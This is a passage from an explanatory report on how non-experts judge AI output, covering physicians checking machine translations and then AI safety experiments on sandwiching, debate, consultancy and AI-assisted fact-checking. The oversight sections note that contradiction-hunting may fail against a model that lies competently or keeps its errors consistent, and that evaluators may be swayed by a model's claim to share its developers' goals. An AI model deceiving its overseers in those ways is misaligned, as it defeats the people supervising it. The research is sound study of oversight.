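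The main measure was *confidence-weighted accuracy*. A right decision raises the physician's score and a wrong one lowers it, in proportion to the stated confidence, so a wrong decision made with full confidence lowers it five times as much as one made with the lowest. The average ranges from −100, for someone always wrong and always certain, to 100.

The quality labels raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. With backtranslation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be chance.

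The result was the opposite for the dangerous sentences. Among physicians who saw the backtranslation, 97% refused to hand over the life-threatening seizure sentence, compared with 80% of those who saw the label. The figures were 94% and 53% for an instruction to take two antibiotics, doxycycline and Keflex, and 91% and 37% for a sentence explaining that surgeons had drained the patient's knee.

The labels explain some of this. The antibiotic and knee sentences were in the middle band, so the physicians had read that most of the meaning was there. The seizure sentence had the worst label, but one physician in five would still have given it to the patient. A reader has to take a label on trust but can see from "Clonazepam-am-bridge" that the sentence has gone wrong.

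Yet the physicians preferred the labels. When asked how confident they would be using the tool at work, they gave the quality estimation system an average of 2.6 out of 5, while those who had seen backtranslations gave Google Translate 1.6. The lower rating may have been more appropriate, since bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate.

### Better judgement or more caution?

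To show that backtranslation improved physicians' judgement, a study has to show that they caught more errors and still accepted the good translations. Catching errors isn't enough, because a physician who refused every translation would catch every dangerous error.

The published averages suggest that physicians with backtranslation often made the wrong decision when a translation was adequate. On the six dangerous sentences with published results, they were right 87% of the time on average. If their confidence averaged about four out of five whether they were right or wrong, their score of 8.6 means that they were right on about 55% of all sentences, and on slightly less than half of the other 22, most of which had adequate translations. The corresponding figures for physicians with quality labels are 46% on the six dangerous sentences and about two thirds on the rest. These are rough estimates,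 but they fit Mehandru and colleagues' finding that the label group did better on adequate translations and the backtranslation group on inadequate ones.

Backtranslation seems mainly to have made physicians more cautious, which isn't surprising when even a good translation can come back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Refusals also rose with the danger, which is some evidence of discernment. Physicians with backtranslation refused the three moderately harmful sentences 71% to 89% of the time, the two highly harmful ones 91% and 94%, and the life-threatening one 97%. They could apparently tell a very bad translation from a fairly bad one, but had more trouble telling a fairly bad one from a good one.

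Whether caution is worth it depends on what happens after a refusal. If a translator can correct the sentence within the hour, refusing a good translation does little harm. If nobody is available, the patient may go home with instructions only in English.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about the benefit of the labels. No group judged the sentences a second time without help, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about them again. The researchers also chose sentences that were likely to cause trouble, and a physician would see fewer bad translations in ordinary instructions.

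### Four aids compared

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more aids and published enough detail to distinguish better judgement from greater caution. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine sharing official COVID-19 information with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Participants saw 20 translations, of which bilingual raters had judged half good enough to share and half in need of review. For each translation, participants decided whether to share it, first without help and then with one of four aids. The analysis covers 72 people, 18 for each aid.

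| Aid | Right decisions | Bad translations refused | Good translations accepted | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 50.9% | 73.3% | – |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 54.6% | 75.3% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 13.3% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 62.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |
| Question-answer table | 76.5% | 68.7% | 84.8% | 7.8% |

Without help, people refused about half of the bad translations, as they would have by tossing a coin. Every aid except highlights improved their decisions by more than chance would explain. Highlights appeared only on the Spanish text, and one participant found it "pointless" to learn that a word was wrong without learning what it meant.

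In this experiment, backtranslation improved judgement. The 18 people who used it made 180 decisions about good translations and 180 about bad ones. After seeing the backtranslations, they accepted 146 of the good ones, up from 125, and refused 112 of the bad ones, up from 91. If they had only become more cautious, they would have accepted fewer good translations.

People who used the question-answer table scored highest, but they had also started higher, at 65.9% against 60.3% for those who used backtranslation. The two groups improved by nearly the same amount, 10.6 and 11.3 percentage points. The final difference between them could also have been due to chance, so the results don't show that the more elaborate table is better than plain backtranslation.

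The last column shows what Ki and colleagues call over-reliance, where someone had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the aid. It was most common with written explanations, at 48 cases. In 31 of those, people had accepted a good translation and then rejected it, perhaps because the explanation mentioned some fault. The more dangerous change, from rejecting a bad translation to accepting it, was about as common with explanations (17 cases) as with highlights or backtranslation (16 each), and less common with the question-answer table (12).

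Participants nevertheless rated explanations as helpful as backtranslation and the table, with all three scoring 4.39 out of 5. One participant wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." People like explanations because they give answers to those who don't know the language, but not knowing the language also keeps people from telling when an explanation is wrong. The same problem arises when doctors use software that explains its advice.

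Even with the best aid, people accepted nearly a third of the bad translations. For someone discharging a patient, that rate matters more than the overall score.

These results may also be better than a physician could expect. The researchers took correct Spanish translations and used a language model to insert most of the errors, for example by leaving out a phrase or changing its meaning. Google Translate then produced the backtranslations. Because it hadn't made the errors, it had no particular tendency to reverse them. If a physician uses one program in both directions, the program may reverse its own errors and so hide them. Spanish also shares many words with English, so participants could sometimes recognise a wrong word, which would be impossible with Chinese characters.

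### More confidence without better translations

In both of these experiments, people could only accept or refuse a translation. In practice they can also reword the English and try again. In a 2021 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, 52 English speakers did this to put web form requests, such as a special request to a hotel, into Czech or Estonian. They could change the English as often as they liked and then rated their confidence in the result from 1 to 5. The software sometimes showed a backtranslation or other aids, and sometimes no aids at all. Native speakers rated the final texts.

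People's average confidence was 4.15 when backtranslation was their only aid and 3.61 when they had no aid. The average translation quality was 4.24 with backtranslation and 4.17 without aid, a difference that could have been chance. Highlights alone lowered confidence to 2.84, although the translations were about as good. Across the whole experiment, confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

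Rewording the English sometimes improved the Czech translation and sometimes made it worse. One user wrote that they were teaching their son English, and the Czech read as if the son were an Englishman. Adding the word "language" fixed it. Another user changed "has expired" to "is out of date" in a question about an identity card, and the Czech then described the card as obsolete. Someone who can't read Czech can't be sure whether rewording has helped or harmed the translation.

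Backtranslation made these users more confident but left physicians very distrustful, probably because the translations in the two experiments differed in quality. The web-form translations were mostly good, with average ratings above 4, so most of their backtranslations looked fine. Nearly half of the translations in the experiment with physicians were bad, and their backtranslations looked bad too. Backtranslation can therefore raise or lower confidence, and in the web-form experiment the extra confidence did not improve the translations that needed correcting.

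### How often is a medical translation harmful?

How much weight a warning deserves depends on how common dangerous errors are. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues ran 647 sentences from 100 sets of emergency discharge instructions through Google Translate, had people translate the results back, and asked clinicians to judge them. In Chinese, 19% of sentences were inaccurate and 8% could have caused significant harm, compared with 8% and 2% in Spanish.

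Some kinds of sentences had worse results than the average. Of the Chinese sentences about medication, 16% were potentially harmful, as were 25% of those whose English original had a spelling or grammar mistake, such as a missing letter that an English reader would hardly notice.

The language also makes a large difference. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, which used community volunteers as raters, found that 6% of sentences were inaccurate in Spanish, 18% in Chinese, about a third in Farsi, and 45% in Armenian.

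The newer study by Kong and colleagues is the closest comparison, because some of the same researchers tested the same kind of text. At least 90% of Chinese sentences were accurate, so the error rate had fallen by about half since 2019. ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than Google Translate in Chinese. The change in harm is harder to judge, because the 2019 figure of 8% is a share of sentences, while the newer figure of at most 6% may be a share of whole sets of instructions. If so, the improvement is much larger than it looks, since a set contains several sentences and each could be harmful.

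The 52% error rate that Martos and colleagues found for Chinese was for short passages. Among complete instructions, 88% of machine translations and 59% of professional translations contained at least one error likely to affect care. The professional rate shows that their standard was strict and that using a human translator doesn't guarantee a translation free of such errors. In Spanish, the program and the professionals each had such errors in 7% of passages. In Somali, the program had them in 92% and the professionals in 13%. The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation program over a language model, partly because it feared that a language model would make things up.

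Other recent studies favour language models, but they are small. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's versions and five in those from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Finding none in 12 translations is encouraging, but that result would not be very unusual even if one translation in five contained such an error. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a pilot study, found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable but flagged one case for vocabulary that differs between Spanish-speaking countries. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate,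 and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, ChatGPT was consistently more accurate than the other two over 20 medical consultations.

The rate of inaccurate Chinese sentences has probably fallen by half or more since 2019. Current models are likely to do better than the ones in these studies, since Wu and colleagues, for example, used versions available in September 2024. There is much less reason to expect a low rate in languages like Somali.

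### What a warning is worth

Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 sentences into Chinese and 8% of the translations are harmful, as in 2019. Suppose also that a physician with some aid flags 70% of the harmful translations and 20% of the harmless ones. The 70% and 20% are invented, but they are close to what people achieved with the better aids in Spanish.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
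| Flagged | 56 | 184 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 736 | 760 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 flagged sentences, 56 (about 23%) are harmful, so more than three in four warnings are false alarms. Of the 760 unflagged sentences, 24 (about 3%) are harmful. The aid usefully reduces the share of harmful sentences that reach the patient from 8% to 3%, but it does not show that any particular sentence is safe.

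Accuracy would be a misleading measure here. A physician who handed over everything would be right about 920 sentences, while one who followed the flags would be right about only 792 but would let through far fewer dangerous ones. In the experiments, by contrast, about half of the translations were bad, so the accuracy scores from those experiments can't show how an aid would perform in a hospital.

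A more cautious physician who flagged 95% of the harmful sentences and half of the harmless ones would miss only 4 harmful sentences. But they would flag 536 of the 1,000 sentences, and 460 of those would be harmless.

Patients receive whole pages, and a page without warnings is weaker evidence of a safe translation than a sentence without one. The instructions in the 2019 study averaged about six and a half sentences. If harmful sentences and false alarms were spread at random, the first physician would flag at least one sentence on 83% of pages, and about 19% of the pages with no flags would still contain a harmful sentence. Real errors probably cluster in difficult instructions, which would make both figures somewhat lower.

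As translation programs improve, a larger share of warnings will be false. If only 2% of sentences were harmful, the first physician would flag 14 harmful sentences and 196 harmless ones, so only one warning in 15 would be real. The unflagged sentences would be safer than before, with fewer than 1% harmful. But physicians who keep finding that warnings are false may stop taking them seriously and miss the few that are real.

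An aid like this is most useful when someone can check the sentences it flags. A bilingual colleague could check 240 sentences much faster than 1,000, although US rules already require a qualified human to review machine translations of critical medical texts, flagged or not. If nobody is available, the physician can rewrite a flagged sentence in plainer English and translate it again. Khoong and colleagues recommend correct spelling, simple grammar and no jargon or colloquial phrases. For example, "stop taking the kidney medicine" is much less ambiguous than "hold".

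The patient can also help, because they can read the translation. Khoong and colleagues suggest having patients read it while someone gives them the instructions aloud. Physicians also use a method called *teach-back*, in which patients explain in their own words what they have to do. Ki and colleagues compare this to their question-answer tables. With an interpreter on the phone, the physician could ask what the patient will do with the kidney medicine before the next appointment. If the patient answered "keep taking it", the physician would learn of the error without using the translation program again. The physician would have to ask before giving the instructions aloud, because a patient who has just heard the right answer may repeat it without noticing that the page is wrong.

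## Can non-experts get reliable answers from an unreliable AI?

The physicians who judged Chinese translations could only accept or refuse a finished text. Someone who can question an AI system at length, or have two systems argue, might find more errors. AI safety researchers test this with *sandwiching* experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. The researchers then use experts or an answer key to score the result.

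### The sandwiching design

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed working with two groups of people, one less capable than a model at some task and the other more capable. The less capable group tries to get the same performance out of the model that the more capable group could. In one example, which is close to the physician's situation, developers first train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from people fluent in both. People who know only one of the languages, with at most a dictionary for the other, then try to train a model to the same standard.

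Cotra started from a puzzle about the language model GPT-3. It had learned from so much medical text that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it was trained to continue a piece of writing, so it tended to imitate a random internet user. A person without medical knowledge had no obvious way to get its best advice, or to tell whether they had gotten it.

The experts must not help the non-experts, because if a doctor coached the non-doctors, their success might only show that doctors can supervise medical advice. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's condition that the training should use no data from experts at all.

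*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to make the model perform well and look at the results, until they are convinced that it does. The experts examine the model only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and run the inner loop again. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to run the outer loop once AI systems surpass the best experts.

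### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues then tried a simpler version. Participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant, but couldn't retrain it. The researchers replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers.

One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. The other answered 100 questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on texts of about 5,000 words. Reading a text normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

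In each group of five, one person scored far higher without help than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the reading test) and also beat the model. The researchers excluded these two people from the analysis because a sandwiching experiment requires participants who know less than the model. The exclusion follows from the design, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

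| | MMLU exam questions | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, shown five solved examples | 61.9% | – |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

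On both tasks, people using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model's best score alone. They scored 18 points higher on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the reading test than they did without it, but still well below the experts.

According to their notes, participants learned on the exam questions to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, and some put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. They reset the conversation between questions because the model tended to produce justifications for its earlier mistakes.

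On the reading test, participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it, so they could verify at least that the quotation was real. On the exam questions, participants could only compare the model's statements with each other and with what they already knew.

That comparison could fail even when a participant did everything right. One question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. In separate conversations, a participant asked the model whether it was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The model answered no both times, and the participant chose democratic. The correct answer was authoritarian. The model's two replies contradicted each other about which style came last, but neither put authoritarian first, so noticing the contradiction would not have been enough to find the correct answer.

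### How sure they were

Access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading test. Their accuracy with the model was 75% and 77% respectively, so on average they were not wildly overconfident.

The combined vote was much less reliable as a guide to its own errors. It reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 of the 22 wrong answers had the highest confidence. On the reading test, about 11 of the 14 errors did. Someone who double-checked only the less certain answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

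The voting method probably explains part of this. It multiplies the four participants' probabilities, so if all four agree and are each 80% sure, the result is near certainty. This would make sense if their judgements were independent, but all four had questioned the same model and could have picked up the same error.

### Who holds the answer key?

The experimenters used an answer key to establish that the participants beat the model after questioning it, that the model was more accurate than most participants were unaided, and that two people didn't fit the design. A person working with an AI has no such key. The experiment shows that questioning this model produced more right answers on these questions, but not that the participants could tell which of their answers were wrong.

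Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them discover which strategies worked. They acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of real oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. The feedback doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. Accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, and the questions were too varied for one answer to help with the next.

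Unlike this simplified version, the full sandwiching design would test whether non-experts are right when they are convinced by an answer, because the inner loop ends when they are convinced and experts then judge the result. For someone like the emergency physician, the most useful result would be how often non-experts declare an answer safe when it isn't. An average accuracy of 75% doesn't measure this, because non-experts could score 75% whether or not they knew which of their answers to doubt.

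### Where the gain came from

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have used a simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

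The difference in length is weak evidence for this, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations anyway. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the result. The exam questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the participants did on their own. If they kept the answers they knew and took the model's answer to everything else, and it was right 57% of the time, they would score about 76%, close to the 75% they scored with the model's help.

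This calculation assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. Both assumptions are probably too generous, so questioning the model may also have helped. Still, most of the gain could have come from combining two sources of knowledge with different gaps, even if nobody was good at spotting false answers. On the reading test, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success.

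To reduce the role of prior knowledge, they ran a new experiment with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and their instructions included the tips from the 2022 participants. Half also read a short argument for each option beforehand, which didn't raise their accuracy overall.

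People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its direct answers.

Each person had exactly one question that the model got wrong when asked directly. In 72 of these 192 cases, the person still answered correctly. But the overall score implies that people answered incorrectly in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right, which more than cancelled out the corrections.

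Recchia and colleagues read the 72 successful conversations. In 20, the model happened to give the right answer. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. So some people without expertise can find errors by questioning a model. But the researchers doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lies competently, or one whose errors are consistent with each other.

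### What evaluators believe about the system

People who simply accept a model's answers get a respectable score when the model is usually right, but they do nothing to supervise it. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues examined how knowing that a model is usually right affects people who are trying to check it.

The study recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions from the same four areas. They worked over several weeks and were each paid at least $840. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were right. One group also received research suggestions written by the model.

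After this work, the group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, also scored 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm, especially as two others in the group scored 50% and 58%. But these results give no sign that the AI's answers helped people who could search the web.

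When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it. A $15 bonus for each right answer, introduced partway through, didn't prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, even one that didn't settle the question. A long wrong answer can contain many true statements for a person to confirm. The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that on hard legal or medical questions the web itself led many people to the wrong option. Testing this would require a large group who researched the questions without knowing the AI's answers.

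Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators who can guess what a capable model would say might be influenced as if they had seen its answer, even before they use any method of oversight. They give the example of an evaluator who has to decide whether a model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The evaluator already knows that the model is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

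### Judging a debate between two AIs

If a single adviser is hard to resist, a second could argue against the first. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The hope is that keeping up a lie is harder than exposing one, which would give the honest side an advantage.

Early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions from the same reading test that Bowman and colleagues used. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Their judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer and so is right only half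 the time.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, including when they were wrong. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models as judges and found that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

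The hidden text probably matters because it leaves the judge, who understands the language and the question, lacking only some facts that a debater can supply. The emergency physician lacks a skill, so even if a debater pointed to the Chinese word for "bridge" and explained why it was wrong, the physician would have to take the explanation on trust.

More recent experiments have tested people who may start with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true, such as one comparing cloth masks with surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, one copy argued for a randomly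 assigned verdict.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 English speakers recruited online. Each participant judged one dispute about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the technology in general.

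| Experiment | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing a single adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a judge started with the right verdict and a single adviser argued against it, the judge still had the right verdict afterwards only 49% of the time. Debate protected mainstream judges in particular, who abandoned a right answer in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser. For sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller and could have been due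 to chance.

Debate improved judges' scores by 16 points in Carro and colleagues' study, but this left them less than eight points above the 50% that guessing would give, because they started below it. The reported percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group, so the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance. The vote did best, although groups who discussed a debate after judging it were no more accurate afterward (62%) than before (63%).

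### Could the judges tell when they were right?

Debate also made judges better at knowing how much to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and worse after hearing one adviser. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

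Carro and colleagues tested whether judges' confidence could identify reliable judgements. Among people who had judged a debate, 61% of all judgements were right. Keeping only those made with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75%, but left just 28% of the judgements. Filtering by confidence helps when the correct answer is unknown, because judges know how confident they are when they decide, but a quarter of the remaining judgements were still wrong.

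Debate also looks better than it might be in practice because it is compared with a single adviser who is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A real AI system normally gives the answer it considers right, an arrangement Recchia and colleagues call *open consultancy*. In July 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern leading model.

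The later experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't change this, since its advisers also argued for assigned answers. Its results suggest that asking an AI directly would have worked much better. Five commercial models given the same disputes without any debate were right about 85% to 93% of the time, while the best human result after a debate was 65%. But believing a model's answer about mirror life assumes that the model is trying to tell the truth, which is what a supervisor is supposed to find out.

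### Do the results carry over to stronger models?

Cotra expected that methods that succeed in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working when models overtake the experts. She argued that if the same tools help people of very different abilities in many fields, and contain none of the experts' own knowledge, there is no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best human to slightly better. The debate results offer some support, since debate helped people with GPT-4o in 2025 and with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026.

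The 2022 result is harder to extend to better models. If people gained mainly by supplying answers that the model got wrong, they would have less to add to a better model. In the rough calculation above, people who knew 43% of the answers could add 18 percentage points to a model that was right 57% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would add only two, even if they never overruled a right answer.

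Harder problems can also make the judge's own part harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when a method splits open-ended research into pieces, experts are likely to disagree about some of them, such as how much weight to give an experiment. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but the experiments in this section all had questions with one right answer, so they can't show how often that is true. The task in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) is more open-ended. Non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, and experts then rate how closely the document matches what the user wanted.

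AI judges are easier to test at many levels of ability, and experiments with them suggest that success depends heavily on the gap between judge and model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer succeeded less often in all four as the other side grew stronger. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with ordinary debate, this helped the weakest judge by an average of 6.3% but made two stronger judges slightly worse, so a method that works for one judge may be the wrong choice for another.

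AI judges aren't simply weaker versions of people, however. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. The human judges started much lower and gained more. Results from AI judges are therefore a reason to test people at several levels of ability, but they can't replace those tests.

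A reader of Cotra's post expected sandwiching to run into the familiar problem that human feedback rewards work that merely looks good. The reader compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract, when the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, and the reader doubted that they had found a good solution. Cotra agreed that the danger is serious but thought that trying to solve sandwiching problems could lead to ways of going beyond human feedback.

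Cotra also considered how to test a method when nobody is better than the model. Researchers could wait for the outcome, for example by checking a model's stock picks a year later, but that helps only where outcomes become visible in time. They could also look inside the model for signs of why it gives its answers. Or they could give experts and non-experts the same AI assistance and see whether both groups train models that behave alike. If the models behaved differently, the assistance hadn't made up for the non-experts' lack of knowledge. Similar behavior would be encouraging, but an error in the shared assistance could mislead both groups.

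## What kind of AI help lets people catch the AI's mistakes?

Help from an AI system can make people more accurate overall while they catch fewer of the system's own errors, as happened with one of the two kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tried. Supervisors need help that lets them catch more of those errors. Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for such help by showing different parts of one AI system's output to different people.

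Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used fact-checking as the task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. A representative sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

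The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time. Raters recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence.

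### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining runs that gave it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs gave "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5.

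The AI's confidence score measures how often it reaches the same verdict when it starts over, so an error it makes every time gets full confidence. On these sentences, though, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the researchers used the human majority answer instead of the AI's. The human majority was right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, so the switch added about 30 correct answers and raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

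The AI's verdict was final for the other 1,638 sentences. It was right on about 92% of them, which leaves about 125 errors that no person would have looked at. The gain may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 based on its results on the same sentences. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

### Ten ways to show the same output

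Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on these 280 sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unassisted group could be due to chance.

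| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reasoning, confidence or both, without a verdict (two groups) | Better | No clear change |
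| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right. But their overall score of 69.8% implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Unassisted raters scored 67.3% overall, so the large gain in accuracy when the AI was right was almost cancelled out by the large loss when it was wrong.

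Raters still followed wrong verdicts when they could see the AI's confidence score, which was low for all of these sentences. In a separate test, raters could double their hour's pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus, raters who worked alone did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still did much worse on them than unassisted raters.

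Only the group with search results and quoted evidence became clearly more accurate overall, reaching 73.3%. Plain search results made no clear difference to accuracy and took people the longest to work through. The opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, didn't help either, perhaps because raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group. The model also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

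### What a person can do with evidence

In one sample output, the AI rater assesses whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It gives the verdict "accurate", with 95% confidence, followed by quotations stating that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of raw strawberries contain 58.8 mg.

Someone who sees only the verdict has to judge it by what they know about the AI, such as how often it is right or how sure it seems. If they also see the quotations, they can compare 58.8 with 40 and reach their own conclusion. They don't have to trust the AI about the wording, because software checked that each quotation matched the text from the web page. But they still depend on the AI to have searched in the right places, since it can mislead people with genuine quotations if it quotes only one side.

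*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, in general, an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one example, an AI states that a maze has a way out. Without more information, a person has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawn path can help even if the AI is wrong more often than the person, because its errors are easy to spot.

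Many explanations show how the AI reached an answer rather than whether it is right. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects but calls the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may show exactly what led to the label, but a reader who looks only at them will think the label is correct. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Einstein was born, because a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm settles it.

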